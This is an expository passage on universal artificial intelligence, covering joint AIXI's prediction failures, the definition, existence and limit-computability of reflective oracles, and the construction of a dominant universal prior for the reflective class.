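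This reply is convincing for anvils and faulty arms, because those environments are in the class, but it is weaker for other agents. An environment that contains another agent like AIXI is outside AIXI's class, whereas a computable agent's equals are also computable, so some program describes them. Membership therefore matters most in games, where each player tries to predict others who reason the same way.

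### Predicting actions and percepts together

One could try to make AIXI part of its world by having it predict its own actions as it does its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies the ordinary universal prior M to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts, uses M to predict the percept that follows each action, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under these predictions.

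Actions change the weights of the hypotheses in joint AIXI, but not in AIXI's own mixture, where they are only inputs. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one assigns 90% probability to the agent taking action 1, while the other assigns 10%. When the agent considers action 1, the first hypothesis gets 90% of the weight, and when it considers action 2, the second does. Because the two actions are evidence for different hypotheses, joint AIXI may expect different outcomes from them. Wyeth and Hutter relate this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it.

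This does not put joint AIXI inside its own class. It chooses actions by maximising expected reward, which is harder to compute than the hypotheses in M, so the sequence of actions and percepts doesn't come from any of those hypotheses. Since Wyeth and Hutter can't guarantee much about the actions, they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Under that assumption, joint AIXI's predictions can fail in a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had already proved that M can fail on an uncomputable sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it. Each such pair of bits corresponds to an action and its reward. So for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct next reward does not converge to 1, and the total probability it assigns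 to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture always assigns them at least a fixed positive probability, because this environment is one of its hypotheses, so joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's either.

Solomonoff's normalisation repairs this failure. With M_norm in place of M, the probability of the correct next percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment of AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. In the copying environment, M must therefore assign less and less probability to the wrong reward, and the missing probability keeps the correct reward's probability from converging to 1. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments with random percepts, but this is an open problem.

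The theorems concern joint AIXI's predictions and do not show that it acts badly. When it chooses its own actions, it may never produce the sequences on which its predictions fail. But nobody has proved that it learns to act well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle a better approach, because its actions come from within its hypothesis class and there is no need to treat them as an adversary's.

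## Reflective oracles

An oracle that returns the outputs of programs leads to a contradiction if those programs can consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, instead use an oracle that answers whether a probability lies above or below a given threshold. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. This randomness lets programs query the oracle about themselves and each other without contradiction.

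### Thresholds and permitted answers

A question to the oracle O consists of a probabilistic Turing machine T, a history x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. T reads x and samples the next bit, and it may call O while it runs. Roughly, the answer 1 means that T prints 1 with probability above p, and 0 means that this probability is below p. Every call uses fresh randomness.

Let λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) be the actual probabilities that T, running with O, prints 1 or 0. In the form that Kusum gives, O is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q with

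λ(1|x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − λ(0|x)

such that the oracle always answers 1 when p < q and always answers 0 when p > q. When p = q, it may answer 1 with any probability.

If T is certain to print a bit, the two bounds coincide and q is the actual probability of a 1. Otherwise q can lie anywhere in an interval whose width is the probability that T prints nothing. For example, if a machine loops forever with probability 1/4 and otherwise prints a fair bit, it prints 0 and 1 with probability 3/8 each, so q is between 3/8 and 5/8. The oracle must answer 1 for the threshold 1/4 and 0 for 3/4, but the definition does not determine its answer for 0.45.

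Earlier versions of reflective oracles gave useful answers only about machines that always halt. Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2015), recounts in *Forum Digest* that one version returned 0 for any machine that does not halt with every oracle, which complicated the definition of a Solomonoff-style prior. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) removed the restriction by treating every machine as if it printed forever and filling in the missing output with an arbitrary distribution. Its oracles answer questions about whole strings of output. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* then pointed out that questions about single bits suffice, because each machine can take the history as input and print only the next bit, and the probability of a string is the product of these next-bit probabilities.

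### A machine that prints the less likely bit

Suppose a program T queries the oracle about whether T prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. T can refer to itself in this way because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can contain a complete description of itself.

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this question. T then prints 0 with probability r and 1 with probability 1 − r. Since it always prints something, q = 1 − r. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so r would be 1 and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, r would be 0 and q would be 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, which requires r = 1/2, so the oracle's answer and T's output are both fair coin flips. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this question in the same way.

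At the threshold, the oracle may have to answer 1 with a probability other than 1/2. Suppose the machine asks the question three times and prints 0 only if all three answers are 1. Now q = 1 − r³, and the same reasoning forces q to be 1/2. The oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability r = the cube root of 1/2, about 0.794.

If a machine instead prints the answer it receives, then q = r, and there are three consistent solutions. The oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0, or flip a fair coin. The definition can therefore fail to determine q even for a machine that always halts.

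### Why a reflective oracle exists

These examples involve one machine at a time. A reflective oracle has to solve the same problem for infinitely many machines that may all ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a solution exists by considering two infinite lists of numbers together. The first gives the probability of answering 1 to each question. The second gives a value q for each machine, where the description of a machine includes its input and the current contents of its tapes. Each step of a computation then leads from one machine to another. The lists have to obey these rules:

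- The probability of answering 1 is 1 if q > p, 0 if q < p, and anything from 0 to 1 if q = p.
- A machine that halts with output 1 has the value 1, and one that halts with output 0 has the value 0.
- If a machine's next step is deterministic, it has the same value as the machine that results from the step.
- If its next step is a coin flip or an oracle call, its value is the average of the values of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

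Any two lists that obey all the rules define a reflective oracle. By induction on n, the value q is at least the probability that the machine prints 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it prints 0 within n steps. As n grows, these bounds converge to the ones in the definition. If a machine is stuck in an endless loop, every state in the loop must have the same value, but the rules don't restrict what that value is.

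Given any two lists, the rules produce two new ones. The rules sometimes leave a choice, so each pair of lists has a set of possible new pairs. A solution is a pair that belongs to its own set. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees a solution if the space of all pairs is compact and convex, each set of new pairs is non-empty, closed and convex, and the rules carry over to limits. The space is compact and convex because every number in the lists lies between 0 and 1.

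The machine that prints the less likely bit shows why the oracle has to randomise. As q increases, the probability r of answering 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at q = 1/2. The machine requires r = 1 − q, a line that passes through the gap at the jump. Letting r take every value from 0 to 1 at q = 1/2 closes the gap, and the line then meets it at r = 1/2. In general, allowing every probability at the threshold makes the sets of new pairs convex, which Kakutani's theorem needs.

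Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for some finite sets of questions. The machines in the set may call the oracle only on questions from the set, and each may make at most B calls. The proof builds a game with one main player for each question, who chooses the answer 1 or 0. The player's utility is the probability that the machine prints 1 if the player chooses 1, and the question's threshold p if the player chooses 0. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, each main player's probability of choosing 1 is a consistent probability for the oracle to answer 1 to that question. A machine's calls must have independent answers, so additional players copy each main player's probabilities, and further players give them an incentive to copy correctly. A set of n questions needs n(2B + 1) players. The machine that prints the less likely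 bit needs three, since it has one question and makes one call.

### An oracle that a program can approximate

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues nevertheless proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

The program that approximates the oracle starts by numbering all the questions. At stage k, it considers candidates that give each of the first k questions a probability of answering 1 that is a multiple of 2^(−k). To test a candidate, it simulates the machines in these questions for k steps. When a machine calls the oracle, the program uses the candidate's probabilities for the two answers, each reduced by a small margin. It ignores any run that doesn't finish within the k steps or that calls the oracle on a question beyond the first k. The simulation therefore gives lower bounds on the probabilities of printing 0 and 1, and the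 program rejects any candidate whose answers conflict with these bounds.

Suppose the question about the machine that prints the less likely bit is among the first ten, and the machine finishes within ten steps. With the margin of 2^(−k) that Wyeth and colleagues use, a candidate that answers 1 with probability 3/4 fails the test at k = 10. The machine would print 0 with probability at least 3/4 − 1/1024, which is more than 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Only the values 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass.

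After accepting a candidate at stage k, the program looks for one at the next stage that also passes and changes the earlier probabilities by at most 2^(−k−1). If there is none, it goes back and tries a different candidate. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the program can return to it only finitely often, and its choice there eventually becomes permanent, although no one can tell when this has happened. The allowed changes shrink fast enough for the probabilities to converge. The result is reflective because any violation of the definition would show up in the tests at some finite stage.

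The search is explicit but impractical, because there are more than 10^30 possible candidates at stage 10. The proof still depends on the fixed-point theorem, which shows that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's probabilities gives candidates that pass every test, so the search can continue forever.

No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could estimate the oracle's answer probabilities, a machine could estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether that machine prints 1 with probability above 1/2. The machine could then print 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Because the machine uses no randomness, the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and the machine's output would always contradict that answer. The earlier machine avoids this contradiction because it only receives a random answer and does not compute the answer's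 probability.

Leike and colleagues use the same argument to prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem. A halting oracle would let a machine estimate any limit-computable function, including the reflective oracle's own answer probabilities. One also cannot test whether a program halts simply by asking the reflective oracle about a machine that runs the program and then prints 1. If the program halts, q = 1, but q can be any number from 0 to 1 if it never halts, so the oracle may give the same answers in both cases.

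### Finding q by binary search

A machine can use the oracle to find q to any desired precision. Suppose q = 0.3. The machine first queries the oracle with the threshold 1/2 and gets the answer 0, so q is at most 1/2. It then queries the midpoint of the remaining interval and continues in the same way.

| Threshold | Answer | q lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 and 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/2 |
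| 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 and 3/8 |
| 5/16 | 0 | 1/4 and 5/16 |
| 9/32 | 1 | 9/32 and 5/16 |

Each answer halves the interval, so ten questions determine q to within 1/1000. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves q at one end of the new interval. If q = 3/8, for example, the third answer leaves either the interval from 1/4 to 3/8 or the one from 3/8 to 1/2. All later answers are certain, and the interval shrinks towards 3/8.

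The search passes T's description to the oracle without running T, so it works even if T loops forever or queries the oracle about the machine doing the search. Approximating T's actual output probabilities from below would require simulating T, and the simulation might never account for the missing probability.

The completion of T is the probability measure that, after every history, gives the next bit probability q of being 1 and probability 1 − q of being 0. Each of these is at least as large as T's own probability for that bit. For the machine that loops with probability 1/4, Solomonoff's normalisation would give each bit probability 1/2. A reflective oracle may give a 1 any probability from 3/8 to 5/8, and this probability may differ between histories. Wyeth and colleagues point out that two machines with the same output probabilities may have different completions.

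### Estimating and sampling completed measures

Every completion is oracle-estimable, meaning that a machine with the oracle can compute its next-symbol probabilities to any precision. The machine does this by binary search. Every completion is also oracle-sampled, because such a machine can print each symbol with exactly the right probability.

To sample a bit that is 1 with probability q, the machine reads random bits as the binary digits of a number u between 0 and 1. It prints 1 if u is below q and 0 if u is above q. For each digit of u it reads, it queries the oracle once more about q, which narrows u and q to intervals of equal length. Once the two intervals differ, their order determines which number is larger.

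If q = 0.3 and the first random bit is 1, then u is at least 1/2 and q is at most 1/2, so the machine immediately prints 0. If the first two bits are 00, then u is at most 1/4 and q is at least 1/4, so it prints 1. After k rounds, the machine is still running with probability 2^(−k). It therefore halts with probability 1, after two rounds on average, and prints 1 with probability q.

Since this sampling machine almost surely prints a bit, completing its output distribution changes nothing. For proper probability measures, next-symbol probabilities are therefore oracle-estimable exactly when they can be oracle-sampled. Semimeasures, however, can be oracle-sampled without being oracle-estimable. If the oracle is limit computable, one example is the output distribution of the machine that runs a given program and then prints 1, because an estimate of the machine's actual output probability would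 reveal whether the program halts.

The reflective class consists of the completions of all probabilistic machines for one fixed reflective oracle. One can list it by going through the machines and completing each one, without repairing any or finding out which ones halt. Every member is a proper measure, and a single procedure estimates any of them from its position on the list. Ordinary programs cannot list the estimable measures in this way.

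The diagonal argument against such a list no longer produces a contradiction. Let D be a machine that computes its nth bit by querying whether machine n's completion gives 1 a probability above 1/2 after D's output so far. D then prints the opposite of the answer. D is itself on the list, at some number m, so its mth query is about itself. At that step D prints whichever bit it is less likely to print, which is consistent only if its output is a fair coin flip. Because the class can contain such machines, it can also have a dominant member.

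### What "lower semicomputable with oracle access" leaves unclear

Without an oracle, a probabilistic machine can sample from exactly those next-symbol probabilities that are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below. Leike and colleagues therefore used "lower semicomputable" for machines with an oracle too. Wyeth and colleagues consider this usage potentially misleading, because the equivalence may not hold when the oracle answers at random.

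To approximate T's output probabilities from below, one adds up the probabilities of all runs that print a given symbol. If T calls the oracle, the probability of a run depends on the probabilities of the oracle's answers. For the machine that calls the oracle three times, the relevant answer probability is 0.794, but each call returns only a 0 or a 1. Counting the answers from any finite number of calls does not give a guaranteed lower bound on this probability.

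To get a guaranteed bound, a second machine can send the oracle the same query and print the answer. This machine always halts, so its q is exactly 0.794, and a binary search for that q gives reliable lower bounds. But the search may differ between runs, because the oracle's answer is random whenever a threshold equals q. The usual definition of lower semicomputability requires a fixed sequence of guesses, whereas the sequence here can be random.

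Wyeth and colleagues avoid the problem by calling such probabilities "O-sampled", which refers only to what the machine prints. The distinction is easy to miss, and Wyeth's forum post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth* corrects a proof in their paper that mentions oracle access where it should not.

### More than two symbols

Leike and colleagues used a looser definition that lets the oracle answer at random for any threshold between λ(1|x) and 1 − λ(0|x). There may then be no single point where the answers switch from 1 to 0, and the result of a binary search can be random. They define the completed probability of a 1 as the average of the possible results. For the machine that loops with probability 1/4, an oracle that flips a fair coin for every threshold from 3/8 to 5/8 gives an average of 1/2, by symmetry.

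This definition is hard to extend to larger alphabets. With two symbols, the probability of a 0 is one minus the probability of a 1, but with three, the oracle must give a separate answer for each symbol, and the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1. For a machine that never prints anything, the bounds alone would allow a probability of 0.9 for each of the three symbols.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore return to a single switching point and add the symbol a to the question. For each machine and history, there must be values q_a that sum to 1, each at least as large as the actual probability of printing a. These conditions imply the upper bound in the two-symbol definition. For example, if three symbols have actual probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the first value can be at most 0.7, because the other two must total at least 0.3.

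The only substantial change to the existence proof is to restrict the values for each machine to lists that sum to 1. Averages of such lists also sum to 1, so the fixed-point theorem still applies. To find a limit-computable oracle, the program runs two more tests on each candidate. For every machine and history, it takes the largest threshold with the answer 1 for each symbol and checks that these thresholds sum to at most 1. It also takes the smallest threshold with the answer 0 for each symbol and checks that these sum to at least 1. As the program considers more thresholds, both totals converge to the sum of the q_a, which must therefore be 1.

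An agent's history contains both actions and percepts, so Wyeth and colleagues also give symbols types. The oracle can complete a machine's output to a distribution over actions alone or over percepts alone. If a machine prints a symbol of the wrong type, the oracle treats the machine as if it had not halted and reassigns the probability to symbols of the right type.

### How much the choice of oracle matters

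One objection to reflective oracles is that they give non-halting machines predictions with no basis in the machines' programs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that for any probability measure, computable or not, some reflective oracle gives that measure as the completion of a machine that never prints anything. Because this machine need not call the oracle, one can choose its values first and then use the fixed-point theorem to find consistent answers about all other machines. A single oracle can't cover every measure because there are only countably many machines.

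Some of these oracles can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. Take a machine that loops forever on every input, and let q be 0.9 if the input is the text of a halting program and 0.1 otherwise. An oracle with these values can determine whether a program halts with one question, at the threshold 1/2. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Leike and colleagues, because such an oracle is not limit computable. But it does mean that "computable with a reflective oracle" is a definite level of difficulty only when the oracle is specified.

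The main reply is that dominance needs only a lower bound. *Multibit reflective oracles* gives this reply for a prior that selects a machine at random and runs it. Completion can raise the probability of a string but never lower it. If the prior selects a machine T with probability 1/8, the completed prior gives every string at least 1/8 of the probability that T gives it, however the oracle distributes the missing probability.

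The reply also covers every estimable measure ν, because Wyeth and colleagues construct a single machine whose completion is ν for all reflective oracles. The machine estimates ν(xa)/ν(x) and samples the next symbol from the result. It may fail to halt if ν(x) = 0, but the completion's predictions after x don't matter in that case, because x already has probability zero.

The choice of oracle still matters despite the lower bound, because the bound compares the prior with T's behaviour under the same oracle, and that behaviour can depend on the oracle. The machine that prints the answer it receives always prints 1 under some reflective oracles, always prints 0 under others, and prints 0 or 1 with equal probability under others. The choice matters even more when several agents use an oracle to predict each other, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that the agents all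 share the same oracle. They also leave open whether any non-estimable measures belong to the reflective class for every oracle.

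## Building a universal prior with a reflective oracle

A universal prior for the reflective class must dominate every completed measure and must itself be the completion of some machine that uses the same oracle. A mixture of all these measures with positive weights meets the first requirement, since it dominates each of its members. The second is harder to meet because a machine has to sample from the mixture's predictions, which are ratios of string probabilities. The constructions published since 2015 differ mainly in how they handle these ratios and in which weights they allow.

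### Choosing a machine and running it

*Multibit reflective oracles* gives the simplest construction, in which machines print whole sequences and the oracle answers questions about whole strings. A machine S uses random bits to choose another machine T, with a probability that depends on the length of T's program, then runs T and prints its output. S may choose a machine that prints a few symbols and then stops printing. No check can exclude such machines, because a machine could apply the check to itself and then loop exactly when it passes. The oracle still completes S to a proper measure, because it treats every machine as if it printed forever.

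The completed S gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that T gives it. However, the members of the reflective class are completions, and the completion of T may give a string more probability than T does. S also covers the completions because a machine with the oracle can sample any of them exactly. For every T there is a machine T′ whose actual output follows the completion of T, and S chooses T′ with positive probability too. T′ consists of T's program and a fixed sampling procedure, so it is longer than T by a constant.

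The prior was more complicated with the earlier oracles, which were useful only for machines that always halt. It chose one machine and used the oracle to test whether that machine would print forever. If the machine failed, the prior printed 0s forever. If it passed, the prior printed a 1 and then ran the machine. Conditioning on the first bit being 1 excluded the machines that failed. The prior could not keep choosing machines until one passed, because every machine might fail with a faulty oracle, and the old definition required the prior to keep printing with any oracle.

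The weights in the newer construction don't have to sum to 1. Suppose S chooses machine i with probability 2^(−K(i)). To do this, it picks a random point between 0 and 1, assigns segments of that interval to machines as lower bounds on their weights rise, and chooses the machine whose segment contains the point. If no segment ever contains the point, S searches forever and prints nothing, and the oracle supplies a whole sequence. The completed S still gives every string at least 2^(−K(i)) times the probability that machine i gives it. S loses the missing weight only when it chooses a machine, which it does once.

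This relies on an oracle for whole strings. According to *Multibit reflective oracles*, such an oracle can be built from one that answers questions about single bits, but the proof needs three separate tricks. Later papers use machines that read the history and print only the next symbol. Such a machine restarts at every symbol and keeps no record of its earlier choices. If it chose a hypothesis by the original weights each time, it would never learn, so it has to choose by the posterior weights, which are the original weights updated on the history.

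### Rejection sampling

Fallenstein and colleagues obtain the posterior weights by rejection sampling. They first replace each machine T with a machine N that halts with probability 1 and whose output follows the completion of T. N carries out the binary search for q and flips a coin at each step. If the coin lands heads, N prints the oracle's answer to the current question and stops. Otherwise, it uses the answer to choose the next threshold and continues. N therefore prints the nth answer with probability 2^(−n). For q = 0.3, the answers are the binary digits of 0.3 (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …), so N prints 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/32 + … = 0.3.

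Given a history x, the predictor then repeats the following steps until it prints a symbol:

1. Choose a machine N at random according to the weights.
2. Accept N with a probability equal to the one N gives to x. Otherwise, return to step 1.
3. Run N on x and print the result.

One way to carry out step 2 is to let N generate a string of the same length as x and accept N if the strings match.

Suppose "always 1" has weight 2/3, a fair coin has weight 1/3, and the history is 11. In each attempt, the predictor chooses and accepts "always 1" with probability 2/3, and the coin with probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. It starts again with the remaining probability, 1/4. The accepted machine is therefore "always 1" with probability 8/9, which is the correct posterior weight, and the next bit is 1 with probability 17/18.

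Each attempt accepts hypothesis i with probability w_i ν_i(x), so it accepts some hypothesis with probability ξ(x). Repeating until an attempt succeeds selects hypothesis i with probability w_i ν_i(x)/ξ(x), so the predictor prints a with probability exactly ξ(xa)/ξ(x). This takes 1/ξ(x) attempts on average, or about a million if ξ(x) = 2^(−20). If the weights sum to 1, the predictor still halts with probability 1, so completion leaves its probabilities unchanged and the mixture belongs to the reflective class.

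Wyeth and colleagues point out that the result also follows without rejection sampling. If the weights are estimable, a machine with the oracle can estimate ξ(xa)/ξ(x) to any precision, and it can sample from any probabilities it can estimate.

### When some of the weight is missing

Complexity weights sum to less than 1, by an amount that no program can estimate. If the rejection sampler uses them, it sometimes hangs while choosing a machine. Suppose the weights sum to 0.9 and the history has mixture probability ξ(x) = 0.01. Each attempt accepts a machine with probability 0.01, hangs with probability 0.1, and rejects with probability 0.89. Only a rejection leads to another attempt, so the sampler eventually prints a symbol with probability

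0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1) = 1/11, or about 9%.

ξ(x) usually falls as histories get longer, which makes the problem worse. If ξ(x) is one millionth, the sampler returns an answer about once in 100,000 runs.

The oracle completes this sampler as it does any other machine, but the completion may not dominate the class. Suppose "always 1" has weight 0.5, a fair coin has weight 0.25, and the other 0.25 is missing. After a long run of 1s, each attempt accepts "always 1" with probability 0.5, hangs with probability 0.25, and almost never accepts the coin. The sampler therefore prints another 1 with probability about 2/3 and otherwise hangs. Since the sampler makes no oracle calls, some reflective oracle assigns all its missing probability to 0. The completion then gives a run of a hundred 1s probability below 10^(−17), and this probability shrinks to zero as the run grows, so the completion does not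 dominate "always 1". The sampler can hang because of the missing 0.25 at every symbol, whereas the machine S loses that 0.25 only once.

If we know that the weights sum to 0.75, we can divide them by 0.75 and the sampler works. We can't do this for complexity weights, and sometimes we can't do it even when a program can compute every weight exactly. For example, we can run all self-delimiting programs in parallel, list them in the order they halt, and give hypothesis number i the weight 2^(−length) of the ith program on the list. These weights sum to the halting probability Ω, which is uncomputable. So rejection sampling needs an estimable sum as well as estimable weights. Lower semicomputable weights that sum to 1 always satisfy both conditions, so the difficulty arises only when the sum is less than 1.

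### Why the mixture cannot simply be completed

Let π₁, π₂, π₃, … be the members of the reflective class, and let

W(x) = Σ w_i π_i(x), with the sum running over all i,

where the weights are lower semicomputable and may sum to less than 1. A machine with the oracle can estimate each π_i(x), so it can approximate W(x) from below. It would be natural to let the oracle turn W into a proper measure.

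But the oracle can only complete a machine we already have, so we would first need one that prints a with probability W(xa)/W(x). As with the predictions of M, the estimate of this ratio falls whenever the estimate of W(x) rises, and the available upper bounds on W(x) stay too high by the missing weight. Wyeth and colleagues do not know whether any machine with access to the oracle can sample these ratios.

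Complexity weights raise a smaller problem, because different machines can have the same completion. To give a measure only the weight 2^(−K) of its simplest machine, we must not count it again for its other machines. No search can confirm that two completions are equal, but if they differ, a search with the oracle eventually finds a string on which they do. Kusum therefore approximates W from below using finite sets of machines whose completions are known to differ from one another. Each set gives a weighted sum of the probabilities of x, and W(x) is the least upper bound of these sums. One could also sum over machines instead of measures, which would give a measure with several machines a larger total weight.

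### A denominator that the oracle can estimate

Leike and colleagues use environments as hypotheses. An environment receives actions and returns percepts, and each percept is encoded as a string of bits so that the oracle can complete the environment one bit at a time. An environment's posterior weight is normally its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the past percepts, divided by the mixture's probability for those percepts. Leike and colleagues instead divide by the *completed* mixture's probability, which a machine with the oracle can approximate from above and below. The machine can therefore approximate the posterior weights from below, along with the next-percept probabilities they define.

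The completed mixture appears in its own definition. Leike and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because the formula uses the completed mixture only for the history so far, which is shorter than the history whose probability it defines. They conclude that the completed mixture is in the reflective class and dominates it. They note in a footnote that the weights 2^(−K) don't sum to 1, but that this doesn't matter.

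Their reply covers the divisor. But the completed mixture is also one of the environments in the sum, so the formula refers to its next prediction too, and one still has to write the program. Two machines with the same output probabilities may have different completions, so the divisor depends on which machine computes the mixture. That machine has to query the oracle about its own completion, so it needs a description of itself. Wyeth and colleagues supply this step with Kleene's recursion theorem. They call the resulting machine Q. We can write Q̄(x) for the probability that Q's completion gives to the string x. Given a history x, Q works as follows:

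1. It obtains its own description.
2. For each symbol of x, it uses binary search to estimate the probability that Q's completion gave that symbol after the symbols before it. The product of these probabilities is Q̄(x).
3. For each possible next symbol a, it approximates W(xa)/Q̄(x) from below.
4. It turns the rising approximations into labelled segments on the line from 0 to 1 and prints the label at a random point.

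The oracle then completes Q, and Q̄ is the universal prior.

The binary search passes Q's description to the oracle instead of simulating Q, so there is no endless chain of simulations. The denominator concerns only symbols already in the history. But Q̄ belongs to the reflective class, so W(xa) includes a term for Q̄(xa). To approximate that term, Q queries the oracle about the symbol it is going to print. The machine that prints the less likely bit also queries the oracle about its own next symbol, and a reflective oracle answers such queries consistently.

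Step 3 works because the upper bounds on Q̄(x) converge to its true value. If W(xa) is at least 0.20 and Q̄(x) is at most 0.5, then the ratio W(xa)/Q̄(x) is at least 0.4. As the lower bound on W(xa) rises and the upper bound on Q̄(x) falls, the lower bound on the ratio rises towards the true ratio.

Because some of the oracle's answers may be random, two runs of Q on the same history can produce different approximations. But these converge to the same ratios, so the segments labelled a have the same total length in every run. The random point doesn't depend on the oracle's answers, so Q prints a with probability exactly W(xa)/Q̄(x).

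Wyeth and colleagues state the construction for strategies in games, where the history contains both actions and percepts. A strategy generates only the actions, so here W and Q̄ are products of action probabilities, with the percepts taken as given.

### Why Q dominates the class

For step 4 to make sense, the probabilities W(xa)/Q̄(x) must not sum to more than 1. Every π_i is a proper measure, so the values of W(xa) for all symbols a sum to W(x). The probabilities therefore sum to W(x)/Q̄(x), and we need to show that

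Q̄(x) ≥ W(x) for every string x.

The proof is by induction on the length of x. For the empty string, Q̄ is 1 and W is the sum of the weights, which is at most 1.

Now suppose the inequality holds for x. The probabilities that Q uses after x then sum to at most 1, so the segments fit on the line, and Q prints a with probability W(xa)/Q̄(x). Completion can raise this probability but cannot lower it, so Q's completion gives a at least this probability after x. Multiplying by Q̄(x), we get

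Q̄(xa) ≥ Q̄(x) · W(xa)/Q̄(x) = W(xa),

which is the inequality for the longer string.

Q never divides by zero. The fair coin is one of the hypotheses and gives every finite string a positive probability, so W(x) is positive, and Q̄(x) is at least as large. Finally, W(x) is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

Q̄(x) ≥ w_i π_i(x) for every i and x.

Q̄ belongs to the reflective class because it is the completion of a machine, and it dominates every member with that member's weight as the constant. The proof holds for every reflective oracle. It uses the sum of the weights only for the empty string, and this sum need only be at most 1, which confirms the footnote about 2^(−K). If the oracle is limit computable, then so is Q̄.

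### Two steps of the construction

We can trace Q using the weights for which the rejection sampler failed, 0.5 for "always 1" and 0.25 for a fair coin. At the start, Q̄ is 1. Q prints 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 and prints 0 with probability 0.125. It hangs with probability 0.25, so the oracle's value q for the first bit can be anywhere from 0.625 to 0.875. Suppose q = 0.75. Then Q̄(1) = 0.75 and Q̄(0) = 0.25.

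If the first bit is 1, the weighted sum for 11 is 0.5 + 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.5625, and the sum for 10 is 0.0625. Q divides both by 0.75, so it prints 1 with probability 0.75, prints 0 with probability 1/12, and hangs with probability 1/6.

| History x | W(x) | Q̄(x) | Q prints 1 | Q prints 0 | Q hangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
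| 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At the second step, q can be anywhere from 0.75 to about 0.917. The lowest value gives Q̄(11) = 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which equals the weighted sum W(11). So Q̄(11) doesn't fall below W(11) even if the oracle gives all the missing probability to the wrong bit. The same holds at every later step, and a run of 1s of any length keeps a probability of at least 0.5. With the rejection sampler, the probability of such a run could shrink to zero.

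Wyeth and colleagues compare this procedure to Solomonoff's normalisation, which also redistributes missing probability one symbol at a time, but they note that the oracle procedure may change the ratios between predictions. In the example, Q is five times as likely to print 1 as 0 at the first step. Normalisation would keep this ratio and give 1 a probability of 5/6, while the oracle's value of 0.75 makes 1 only three times as likely as 0.

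The missing weight goes to an additional hypothesis, which can be found by subtracting W from Q̄. The difference is nonnegative for every string and equals the sum of the differences for the string's two one-bit continuations. It is 0.25 for the empty string, so dividing all the differences by 0.25 gives a proper probability measure. Q̄ is therefore the mixture of "always 1", the fair coin and this additional hypothesis, which has weight 0.25. The oracle's values determine what the additional hypothesis predicts. With q = 0.75 at the first step, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability, since 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75.

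The probability that Q hangs after a history is the posterior weight of the additional hypothesis. After a 1, it is 1/6, because "always 1" predicted the 1 better. After a 0, it is 1/2, because "always 1" is ruled out. The additional hypothesis always receives the weight that the other hypotheses leave over. It may be too hard to compute to belong to the reflective class, but the proof of dominance doesn't require it to. If the other hypotheses' weights sum to 1, the additional hypothesis has weight 0 and Q̄ is exactly the Bayesian mixture W.

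### Completing M in the same way

The induction uses only three properties of W: a machine with the oracle can approximate W from below, its value for the empty string is at most 1, and its values for the continuations of x sum to at most W(x). Every lower semicomputable semimeasure has these properties, including the ordinary universal prior M, so we can replace W with M in Q's program. Q then prints a with probability M(xa)/Q̄(x). The denominator is again never zero, because M gives every string a positive probability.

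The completion of this modified machine is a proper measure that gives every string at least as much probability as M does. Wyeth and colleagues state their theorem only for mixtures over the reflective class, but it follows that the class contains such a measure. Any universal prior for the class dominates this measure and hence M, so the prior's total log-loss exceeds M's by at most a constant on every sequence.

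M's predictions cannot be approximated from below, so no ordinary probabilistic machine can sample them. With the oracle, we do not need to sample them exactly. Dividing by Q̄(x) instead of M(x) gives probabilities that a machine can sample, and completion makes up for the larger denominator.

### Whether complexity weights were needed

Q's main advantage seems to be that it works with complexity weights, while the rejection sampler fails with them. But cruder, estimable weights give the same guarantee up to a constant. The following derivation uses only results from the papers above, but does not appear in any of them.

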